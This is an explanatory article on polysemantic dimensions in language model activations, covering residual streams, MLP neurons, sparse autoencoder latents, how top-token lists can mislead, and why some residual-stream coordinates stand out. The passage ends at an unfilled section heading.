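# Polysemantic dimensions in language model activations

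## What a dimension is, and what makes one polysemantic

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token it computes long lists of numbers. Each number is an activation, and each position in such a list is a dimension. Researchers who want to know how a model arrives at its predictions often pick out one dimension, run a large body of text through the model, and print the tokens on which that dimension takes its highest values. Sometimes the printout has an obvious theme: if the top tokens are all names of months, the dimension probably has something to do with months. Other printouts look more like this one, which is invented for illustration:

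> Portugal, Ohio, plumber, Kenya, Denise, Nebraska, carpenter, Marcus

These are countries, US states, occupations and first names. A dimension that responds to two or more unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. It is not obvious why training should produce polysemantic dimensions, since a network's later layers would seem to have an easier time using dimensions with one meaning each. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, contains several different lists of numbers, and the meaning of a mixed printout depends on which list the dimension came from.

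### One token's path through a transformer

A language model looks up each token, such as "Barack", in a table to get a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the list that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The residual stream has the same length at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives this length as hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

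Each layer has two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each block adds its result to the stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer *i* is

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, with r⁽⁰⁾ = e,

where e is the embedding, a the output of attention and m the output of the MLP. Nothing overwrites the stream. A layer that needs to remove something has to add its negative.

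An attention head moves information between tokens by taking numbers from the streams of earlier tokens, transforming them, and adding the result to the current token's stream. A mention of the Senate three lines earlier can therefore affect the stream at "Barack".

The MLP handles each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to every number in that longer list, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the length of the stream. The units of the longer list are the MLP neurons. In the simplest design neuron *k* computes

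h_k = g(w_k · x),

where x is the stream (after a rescaling step), w_k is the neuron's list of input weights and g is the nonlinear function. The neuron then adds h_k times a fixed output vector to the stream. The plainest choice for g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Newer models use smoother relatives of it, and some, including the Llama family, also multiply the result by a second weighted sum of the stream.

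After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a more probable next token, so "Obama" scores high after "Barack". Some of that score may not come from the layers in between. Elhage and colleagues point out that the embedding also travels down the stream directly to the unembedding, and that this direct path can store common word pairs like this one.

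### Three things that go by the name "dimension"

People use "dimension" for a residual-stream coordinate (one position in r), for an MLP neuron (one position in h), and for a unit that is not part of the language model at all. This last is the latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train afterwards to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Given activations x, the SAE computes

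f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where W_enc is a learned matrix and the two b terms are learned offsets, and each position in f is a latent. The length of f is up to the researcher. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons and gave them anywhere from 512 to 131,072 latents. A mixed top-token list from a latent may therefore reflect how someone trained the SAE as much as anything in the language model.

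Neurons differ from residual coordinates in that a nonlinear function is applied to each one. Suppose two neurons receive the values 3 and −1. ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same pair is roughly 2.83 and 1.41. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and turning the axes back gives 3 and −1 again. The result depends on which axes ReLU is applied along, so the position of the axes is part of what the network computes.

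The residual stream has no nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. Layers read it through weighted sums and write to it by addition. You could therefore rotate its axes and adjust every matrix that touches the stream to match, and the model would give identical outputs with different numbers in every coordinate. The list of tokens with the highest values on coordinate 412, for example, would change completely.

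Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes a privileged basis when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with those axes. They argue that only a transformer's tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have one, and that it "doesn't really make sense" to inspect single coordinates of the residual stream as if they were neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, adds that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron is interpretable but does not guarantee that it is.

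In large transformers, a few residual stream coordinates carry values up to twenty times larger than any other. This departs slightly from the theory, under which the axes are arbitrary and no coordinate should stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute these large values to the training algorithm.

Arora and colleagues found direct evidence that the choice of list matters in practice. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B picks the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They looked for small sets of units that could preserve the model's preference for the right verb when every other unit was set to its average value. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, after the second matrix. Both lists come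 from the same block and describe the same computation. The researchers hypothesize that the neurons do better because their axes are privileged.

### Features, directions and the trouble with "unrelated"

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is a US state". That will do as a working definition, though nobody has a very good one: Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three candidates and declined to commit firmly to any of them. What they do commit to, as a hypothesis with a fair amount of support, is that features correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and has direction W₁, and likewise for feature 2, then the activations are

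x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A single dimension is the simplest kind of direction, with a weight of 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Most directions combine several dimensions. In the standard example from word embeddings, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives numbers close to those for "queen". This suggests that gender and royalty have directions, but there is no reason to expect either to line up with a single dimension.

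A polysemantic dimension is one that responds to two or more unrelated features. "Unrelated" is hard to define, because many units respond to several things that share a meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in a vision network that respond to dog heads facing either left or right. The network detects the two orientations separately and then combines them, but by any ordinary standard the units have one meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of neurons in language models, calls such neurons "faceted". It gives the example of a cutlery neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons, whereas a neuron that fires for dice and poetry is polysemantic. The paper acknowledges that this distinction is "currently a subjective definition", since it depends on what counts as shared meaning.

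Whether a dimension is polysemantic also depends on how broadly one defines a concept. In the invented list above, Portugal and Ohio belong to different categories if countries and US states are counted separately, but both are places. A dimension whose only two groups were countries and US states would be a weak case of polysemanticity, arguably no case at all. "Plumber" is harder to fit into the same category, because hardly anyone would call an occupation a place.

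If a label can be as wide as one likes, no dimension is ever polysemantic. "Things people write on a form", for example, covers all four groups. Checking which tokens are missing from the list helps to rule out labels that are too wide. If the dimension tracked places, Lisbon, the Danube and Asia should activate it too, and if it tracked entries on a form, so should dates of birth and phone numbers. When they don't, the wide label is wrong even though it covers every token on the list.

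The opposite mistake is to call a dimension polysemantic when it tracks a single concept that the researcher doesn't have. Suppose a dimension tracks the entropy of a physical system. It rises when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix at constant temperature. A researcher who has never studied thermodynamics would reasonably, but wrongly, call it polysemantic because they wouldn't know that both changes increase entropy.

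The word "polysemantic" describes how a dimension looks to an observer with a particular set of concepts, not why it looks that way. The best-known proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, but a dimension can look polysemantic for other reasons.

### Where the word came from

The idea that one unit might serve many meanings is much older than the word "polysemantic". Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguished local representations, in which each entity has its own unit, from distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. They thought sharing units had advantages. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate that gorillas like onions rises automatically,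 because the patterns for the two animals overlap. The same spillover between unrelated items is harmful, and they called it interference. On this view, it is useful for chimpanzees and gorillas to share a unit, but some other explanation is needed when a unit is shared by unrelated items such as plumbers and Portugal.

According to Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, the dominant view in neuroscience for about a century was that one understands a brain by understanding its individual neurons. This view had successes, such as the discovery of cells that respond to edges or faces. Neuroscientists also know of neurons that respond to mixtures of features, a phenomenon they call mixed selectivity.

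For artificial networks, Black and colleagues trace perhaps the first explicit reports of polysemantic neurons to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues and to *Feature Visualization* (2017). *Feature Visualization* studied GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The method started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step until a chosen neuron fired strongly, with an extra term that pushed several such images to differ from one another. For most of the neurons shown, the images varied around a coherent idea, such as different kinds of ball. For unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, they showed cats, foxes and cars. *Feature Visualization* described such cases as "strange mixtures of ideas" and concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. According to its appendix, such neurons begin to appear one layer before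 mixed4e, at about the depth where the network has detectors for particular kinds of animal snout.

Three years later Olah and colleagues returned to the same neuron and called it polysemantic. Their description is a little different: cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs. They also dealt with the obvious objection, that cats and cars might share some subtle visual property that the neuron really detects. The synthetic images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognisable as itself, and no shape halfway between them. This is evidence of a better kind than a list of top examples, because everything in a synthetic image is there because it made the neuron fire. (Researchers have since reread the vision evidence.)

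The essay treated mixed neurons as an obstacle to an otherwise hopeful programme. Its contributors had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and believed that the typical neuron, or failing that some other direction, was understandable. They worried about how mixed neurons affect connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which can't be considered one at a time.

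Neurons in language models turned out to be harder to interpret. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues reported that it was much harder to form hypotheses about MLP neurons than about attention heads. The exceptions were some neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The researchers had expected MLP neurons to be easier to interpret because of the privileged basis. In 2022, Black and colleagues described a neuron from GPT2-Medium that reacts to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Bricken and colleagues found one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, a mixture too varied for any plausible label. In 2026, Arora and colleagues wrote that neurons are generally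 believed not to be an interpretable basis for analysis. Part of their aim was to question that belief.

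## How top-token lists are made, and how they mislead

Most claims that a dimension is polysemantic start from a list of tokens. There are several ways to make such a list, and they can give very different results for the same dimension.

### Three procedures

The most common procedure needs a corpus, meaning a large collection of text:

1. Run the model over the corpus.
2. Record the value of the chosen dimension at every token.
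3. Sort the tokens by that value.
4. Keep the top *k*, where *k* is typically between five and twenty.

Some researchers print only the token, others print the text around it, and others rank whole sentences. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) call the procedure MaxAct in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The usual next step, which they also describe, is to give the top examples to another language model and ask it for a short description, such as "plants". MaxAct is slow because it requires running the model on the whole corpus. For *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) ran OLMo-7B over 20 million tokens of its training data, and storing the strongest examples for all of its roughly 350,000 MLP neurons took about 25 hours.

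A second procedure feeds the model each token in its vocabulary alone and sorts the tokens by activation. Every token gets one value, so rare tokens have the same chance as common ones, and there is no corpus to choose. But the attention heads have no earlier words to draw on, so this procedure can't show that a neuron responds to "bank" only in sentences about rivers. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a similar method used in several earlier studies, which fed models short made-up word sequences and looked for a theme among those that activated a neuron most.

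The third procedure doesn't run the model at all. It multiplies an MLP neuron's output vector, w_out, by the vector u_t that the unembedding matrix holds for each token t. The product

z_t = w_out · u_t

is roughly how much the neuron raises the score of token t when it fires. Sorting by z_t gives the tokens the neuron promotes most at one end and those it suppresses most at the other. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this kind of projection to all of a transformer's weights, including a neuron's input weights. For input weights, the top tokens are roughly the ones whose presence in the stream makes the neuron fire.

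Dar and colleagues kept only the top *k* tokens because a sorted list of 50,000 is too long to read. For input weights, the mathematically exact projection gave top-*k* lists that represented the full vector poorly, so they used an approximate projection whose top-*k* lists represented it better.

Projection also ignores whatever later layers do to the neuron's output, so it tends to work best late in the model. For early neurons, Gerstner and Schütze sometimes compared the weights with the embedding table instead. For neuron 0.3872 (layer 0, number 3872), this gives a list of city names, which fits its activation on "Paris". Another difficulty is that z_t grows with the length of u_t. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, had to exclude "glitch tokens" because their search for meaningful directions kept landing on them. The model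 hardly saw these tokens in training, and their vectors have extreme lengths.

A corpus list shows what activates a dimension, while a projection of its output vector shows how the dimension affects the prediction. The two can differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a unit that activates on sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. Either list alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the unit helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

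They also compared descriptions based on corpus lists with descriptions based on projections. For MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they asked a language model to write sentences that should activate the neuron according to its description, and sentences that shouldn't. The first set activated the neuron more in 86% of cases with corpus descriptions and 71% with projection descriptions. Projection descriptions did better on outputs. They amplified SAE latents in Gemma-2 2B and asked a judge model which of three sets of generated text matched a description. The judge was right 57% of the time with projection descriptions and 49% with corpus descriptions, where guessing would give 33%.

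### Lists from an early sparse autoencoder

David Udell's *Sparse Coding, for Mechanistic Interpretability and Activation Engineering* (2023) lists up to six tokens for each of hundreds of SAE latents from Llama-2 7B and Pythia 70M, a very small open model. The results are old and small in scale. For Pythia, the text came entirely from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and Udell warned that the code could contain meaningful bugs. The tables are still useful because they give the raw tokens, which anyone can try to interpret.

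The rows below all involve places, nationalities, occupations or names. The last column is a judgement, and some of the calls are close.

| Model and layer | Latent | Top tokens | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 | 1724 | Iceland, Finland, Ireland, Poland, Switzerland, Italy | One category: European countries |
| Pythia, 1 | 3578 | actor, scientist, lawyer, engineer, sailor, artist | One category: occupations |
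| Pythia, 1 | 4554 | rugu, Denver, Miami, Washington, Vancouver, Luis | One broad category: places |
| Pythia, 1 | 2509 | humans, Canadians, Australians, Americans, Iceland, Europe | Several groups: peoples and places |
| Pythia, 2 | 154 | US, Americas, Netherlands, Massachusetts, States, bourg | One broad category: places |
| Pythia, 2 | 158 | presidents, pilots, Scholars, founders, Ts, Doctors | One broad category: people by role |
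| Pythia, 2 | 1822 | camel, wolf, Canadian, witch, tar, lawyer | Several groups: animals, a nationality, an occupation |
| Pythia, 3 | 1637 | colonial, Hollywood, Asian, Indonesia, Portuguese, Florida | Several groups: places, nationalities, "colonial" |
| Llama-2, 13 | 26266 | USA, Kingdom, Pennsylvania, States, Poland, Israel | One broad category: places |
| Llama-2, 13 | 34885 | Poland, Pennsylvania, Israel, Brazil, Oregon, Jersey | One broad category: places |
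| Llama-2, 13 | 6009 | vis, Steve, ary, baby, Boston, Scottish | Several groups: names, a city, a nationality |
| Llama-2, 13 | 38011 | teacher, Hero, Arizona, zen, ige, reserved | Unreadable |

Four of these rows list both countries and US states. Every token listed for latents 154, 26266 and 34885 can be read as a place, but the list for latent 1637 also includes "colonial", "Asian" and "Portuguese".

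Even the rows that look clear can be read in more than one way. Five of the six countries listed for latent 1724 end in "-land", and every complete word listed for latent 154 ends in "s". These patterns may well be coincidences, but six tokens are too few to rule out that spelling plays a part. Latent 1822 could represent a single category, living beings, if "tar" is the start of "tarantula".

The top-token list for latent 6009 comes closest to being a mix of unrelated people and places. The list for another latent in the same layer is "Steve, vis, Bern, Donald, ary, Hill", which suggests that "vis" is the end of "Elvis" and "ary" the end of "Hillary". If so, the list for latent 6009 contains three first names, a city, a nationality and a word for a baby. It is hard to think of a label that covers all of these without also covering much that isn't on the list.

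The proportions in the table are weak evidence about SAEs in general, because the rows come from a search for particular subjects. Udell also dropped every Pythia latent whose recorded values were all negative, which left only about 5 in 100. The lists for later layers of Pythia are much harder to read. For example, the list for one latent in layer 4 is "och, Walt, corner, length, composition, dose". In Llama-2, the lists for dozens of latents contain only the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and about ten latents have nearly the same handful of fragments, beginning with "entrepr".

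Udell also made this kind of list for ten dimensions of Llama-2 itself, without an SAE, and none of the lists has an obvious theme. A typical list is "bus, Sund, top, marriage, ander, breakfast". Udell calls these dimensions neurons, but they appear to be residual stream coordinates. If so, there was little reason to expect a theme, since the axes of the residual stream are close to arbitrary.

### One neuron with several lists

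In many recent models, including OLMo and Llama, an MLP neuron has two sets of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze write its activation as

h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x),

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. With the output vector w_out, that makes three weight vectors, and each can be projected onto the vocabulary to give a list of its own.

In neuron 29.9734 of OLMo-7B, the gate vector responds to tokens related to the East in a broad sense, such as "Iran", "Ukraine", and the beginnings of "Kazakhstan" and "Kashmir". The input vector responds mostly to male first names. Someone who pooled the top-token lists for the two vectors would see places mixed with men's names and probably call the neuron polysemantic.

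But the neuron multiplies the two sums, so it fires strongly in the positive direction only when both are high. The name "Muhammad" activates it, and its output vector seems to promote word pieces that could begin a foreign name. This is consistent with one fairly narrow meaning, something like "a man's name from the East", which neither input list would show on its own. The evidence is thin, though. Gerstner and Schütze included this neuron among several that interested them for "not very systematic reasons", and for most of them they did only a quick analysis of the weights.

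Other neurons in the same collection are harder to interpret. In neuron 24.4880, the first four tokens for all three vectors concern the Philippines, but the gate vector also reacts to "Singapore", "Nigerian", "Seoul" and "Bronx". Neuron 30.3883 has both "Virginia" and "Afghanistan" among the tokens its two input vectors react to, but when it activates on "Afghanistan", it promotes pieces of that word, such as "af" and "ghan", and suppresses "Virginia".

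### How a list can mislead

The simplest problem is that a short list can omit some of the groups a dimension responds to. Suppose a dimension responds to countries, US states, occupations and first names, and each place on the list is equally likely to go to any of the four groups. A six-token list will contain all four only 38% of the time, while a twenty-token list will do so about 99% of the time. In practice, the groups rarely have equal chances. If the dimension responds slightly less strongly to occupations than to countries, occupations may never appear on the list.

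Duplicate spellings reduce the number of different words in an already short list. Models usually have separate tokens for the same word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The list for one of Udell's Pythia latents is "What, What, What, what", which is four tokens for the same word. In another latent's list, versions of "what" and "how" fill all six places.

Fragments have a less predictable effect. In latent 154, "bourg" is probably the end of "Luxembourg", and in latent 4554, "rugu" is probably the middle of "Uruguay". A reader who doesn't recognize them will think the lists are messier than they are. "Luis" in latent 4554 could be a man's name, which would make the list a mixture, or part of "San Luis Obispo", another city. The list for a Llama-2 latent, "po, pshire, Jose, aven, Luis, yth", makes the second reading more plausible, since several of those pieces look like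 parts of American place names.

Such cases can be settled only by looking at the surrounding text, which a list of tokens leaves out. In Gerstner and Schütze's sample, OLMo's neuron 28.9766 activated most strongly on the token "Oh", apparently in response to the coming word "well" rather than to "Oh" itself. The next words in the text were ", well", and both the input and output weights of the neuron concern the word "well". The token alone would suggest that the neuron responds to exclamations. A commenter on Udell's post raised the same difficulty about a latent whose list begins "vs, differently, compared". The latent might detect those particular words, or comparisons in general, or it might serve some other function and merely happen to activate on them.

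Top-token lists also ignore the negative end of the range. For an SAE latent with ReLU this doesn't matter, because its values are never negative. But the gated neurons above can take strongly negative values when the gate sum is high and the input sum is well below zero. They then subtract their output vector from the stream instead of adding it. Neuron 30.10972 reached −6.14 at its lowest and only 2.67 at its highest. Its negative values promote the word "when", so a list of its highest values would miss this effect.

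*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with neurons that distinguish one human language from the others. Some of these neurons take negative values for their target language and positive values for the others. LAPE, an existing method for finding language neurons, missed the examples of this kind that the paper shows. On a list of its highest values, such a neuron would appear to respond to every language except its target.

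Finally, a neuron's strongest activations may not be typical of the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues compared two kinds of neuron description for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One was based on the neuron's top examples, and the other was made by splitting its weights into several parts and describing each. For each input that activated the neuron, a judge model picked the description that explained it better. On inputs ranked 100 to 500, it picked the weight-based description 63% to 69% of the time. When compared with descriptions that combined top examples and projections, the weight-based descriptions nearly tied on the strongest inputs and did better on weaker ones. So a description can fit the top examples well and still miss much of what the neuron does at moderate strength. Some researchers try to correct for this by adding examples from lower in the range.

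### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The choice of corpus can completely change what a dimension appears to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an older language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers in its final layer. They call each position in the list a neuron, although it is a coordinate of the residual stream rather than an MLP neuron. They ranked whole sentences instead of tokens.

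The top sentences for neuron 221 changed with the dataset, even though the model stayed the same. In a set of Quora questions, they were questions about the meaning of songs, and anyone who looked only at those would have had a clear and confident interpretation. In Wikipedia, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

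To find out how common this was, the researchers used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top-ranked or random. Two annotators looked at each set, and the table shows how often both found a pattern.

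| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random sentences produced far fewer patterns than the top sentences, so the patterns weren't just imagined. But they differed between datasets, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four. Random directions also did as well as neurons at producing patterns, so a readable list is weak evidence that a dimension is special. MLP neurons could still be better than random directions, because the neurons tested were residual stream coordinates, for which the theory of privileged bases would predict roughly this result.

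Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space, so a simple classifier could use the 768 numbers to tell most of the datasets apart. Second, sentences with similar meanings sit close together throughout that space. The sentences farthest along any direction within one dataset are therefore likely to resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

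They did find some directions with a more stable meaning. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, they checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with about 2% expected by chance. It held across all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than expected by chance. Most of the apparent relationships were therefore tied to particular datasets.

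The illusion makes polysemantic dimensions look simpler than they are. A dimension that responds to several things may appear to respond to only one because the corpus contains few examples of the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Some later work does this routinely. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) counts the distinct concepts that each neuron responds to, using top examples from both chatbot conversations and web pages.

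## Mixing that comes from the choice of axes

A dimension can respond to several unrelated features even in a model that has enough dimensions for all of them. This happens when the axes point in different directions from the features.

### Two features on two axes

Suppose a model has two dimensions and represents two features, "is a country" and "is an occupation", along perpendicular directions. If the axes lie along those directions, each dimension has one meaning. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. A token with country strength c and occupation strength o then has the values

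a₁ = 0.71c + 0.71o and a₂ = 0.71c − 0.71o.

Here are four tokens with invented strengths:

| Token | Country | Occupation | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 2.0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| plumber | 0 | 1.8 | 1.27 | −1.27 |
| Kenya | 1.6 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| carpenter | 0 | 1.4 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

The top-token list for a₁ is "Portugal, plumber, Kenya, carpenter", which looks polysemantic. The list for a₂ begins with "Portugal, Kenya", and the occupations are at the negative end. Someone who read only the top of each list would conclude that a₁ is mixed and a₂ detects only countries, although both dimensions depend equally on both features.

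The mixing loses no information, because adding the two values and multiplying by 0.71 gives back c, and subtracting them and multiplying by 0.71 gives back o. A later layer reads the stream through weighted sums, so it can compute either feature as easily as before, and the mixing is a problem only for a person who looks at one axis at a time.

### The same effect in 768 dimensions

BERT's residual stream has 768 dimensions. A feature direction of length 1 has a value on each axis, called its loading, and the squares of the 768 loadings add up to 1. If the direction is random, the typical loading is therefore 1/√768, or about 0.036. In their paper on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues expect features to be spread across the axes like this wherever the axes are arbitrary. They also point out that drawing every coordinate from a bell curve and rescaling the result gives a random direction.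 The loadings of many random features on one axis therefore almost exactly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.036.

Most features barely affect any given axis, but a few affect it much more. Among 10,000 random directions, the largest loading on one axis is about 0.14, nearly four times the typical size, and around a dozen are above 0.11. Tokens in which one of those features is strong will fill the top of the list. Since the axis has no connection to meaning, there is no reason for those features to have anything in common.

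Ten thousand directions can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so this example also involves superposition. But the mixing doesn't depend on superposition. With only 768 features, all perpendicular, the largest loading on a random axis would still be about 0.11.

The calculation is simplest when one feature dominates each token. Real tokens have many features at once, such as their spelling, their part of speech and the topic of the text. If ten other features are present at equal strength, their loadings add up to a random amount of about √10 × 0.036, or 0.11, which is nearly as much as the largest single loading. Many tokens will then reach the top of the list because their features happened to add up, and the list will have no visible groups. This may be why Udell's lists for what appear to be residual coordinates of Llama-2 have no obvious theme.

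### Why whole groups of related tokens appear

Even when axes are random, related tokens such as Texas and Ohio often appear in the same list, because their vectors are similar.

Suppose the vectors for "Texas" and "Ohio" both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The Ohio vector is then 0.8 times the Texas vector plus 0.6 times a perpendicular vector of length 1. If Texas has a loading of 0.14 on an axis, Ohio's expected loading is 0.8 × 0.14, or about 0.11, give or take 0.02. An unrelated token's expected loading is zero, give or take 0.036. So if Texas happens to have a high loading on an axis, Ohio almost certainly will too, and so probably will most other states. If "plumber" also happens to have a high loading on that axis, "carpenter" will too, for the same reason. The list of tokens with high loadings on the axis then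 contains several tidy groups that are unrelated to each other.

The similarity itself comes at least partly from which words appear near each other in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from co-occurrence alone. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies, these models learn vectors whose dot products approximate

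log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)).

Two words that appear together more often than chance predicts therefore get vectors that point in similar directions.

Karkada and colleagues built a theoretical model of the 48 contiguous US states in which the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between them on the map. From this they worked out that the main directions along which the states' vectors differ should vary slowly across the map, giving neighbouring states similar values. These predictions agreed well with word embeddings, text embeddings and the internal activations of a large language model. An axis close to one of these directions would rank the states roughly by region, and its top-token list might contain several neighbouring states.

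Months behave similarly, except that they form a circle. An axis in the plane of the circle that points towards December would also give high values to November and January, and its lowest values to the summer months. There is no statistical reason to choose December, and another axis in the same plane would produce a list centred on April.

Members of a group don't need to appear together. When the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months from the statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words carry information about the season. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". The researchers expect the same to hold for geography. Their proofs cover only word embeddings. Language models also adjust a token's vector to its context, and the theory doesn't yet explain how.

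### Are residual coordinates arbitrary?

All of this assumes that the axes have no special relationship to the features. There is a good theoretical reason to think this is true of the residual stream, since rotating the stream and adjusting the weights leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) proves that a continuous family of different weights gives the same function. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes the rotation for models with RMSNorm, which rescales the whole stream by its size. Elhage and colleagues tried such a rotation on a trained model with 200 million parameters, and the change in its prediction error was tiny compared with the differences between training runs.

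This shows that a model could use any axes, but training might still settle on particular ones. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random initial weights. For each pair, he looked for the rotation that best mapped one model's activations onto the other's. An SAE trained on one model usually did worse on another than predicting the average activation, but applying the rotation let the same SAE recover 85% to 99% of the variation.

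The rotations looked random. McCann measured how far each was from no rotation at all and got an average of 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Models that used the same axes in a different order would give almost the same value, so his comparison with reorderings is stronger evidence. If every feature had its own coordinate and the models merely numbered them differently, each rotation would be close to some reordering of the coordinates. The nearest reordering was 29.6 away, about what one would find by searching for the best match to a random rotation. So knowing what coordinate 412 does in one copy doesn't help explain what any single coordinate does in another.

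This evidence is limited because the models are very small and rotation doesn't account for every difference between them. After rotation, the activations of individual SAE latents still correlated only modestly across models, at 0.25 to 0.44 on average. A few special coordinates would also hardly change the distances.

### The coordinates that stand out

The few coordinates with extreme values do seem to be special. In Elhage and colleagues' model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, out of 1,280. They measured the effect using kurtosis, which doesn't require choosing a threshold and is higher when a distribution has more extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, each token's coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve, whose kurtosis is 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the same activations at random.

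They then looked for what made the axes special. One possible cause was layer normalization, which treats coordinates separately, but the extreme values remained with a version that doesn't. Another was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which they tested by training models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. These models learned as well as the original, so the model probably doesn't need special axes.

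That left Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights during training. Adam scales each weight's update using that weight's past gradients, so its behaviour depends on which axes the weights are stored in. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't have this dependence. However, Elhage and colleagues did not test Adam directly.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran that test on a model with 12 million parameters trained on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero throughout training with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same prediction error.

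The optimiser is only part of the explanation in larger models. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters. The one trained with Adam had an excess kurtosis of about 1,819. Switching to Muon, an optimiser that doesn't scale each weight separately, did not remove the extreme values by itself. They also had to replace the normalization layers' per-coordinate scale factors with one shared factor, and add a learned matrix next to the embeddings, which they still trained with Adam. With all three changes, excess kurtosis was 0.04, and the average score on ten benchmarks was almost unchanged (41.4 against 41.5).

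So the special coordinates are mostly a side effect of training, and a model can do without them, but they could still end up with a meaning. In a 2026 post on the residual stream, Guda asks whether geometry counts as privileged if it is only statistically unusual, or whether it should also be tied to what the model does. High kurtosis shows only that the geometry is statistically unusual.

### One coordinate, several subjects

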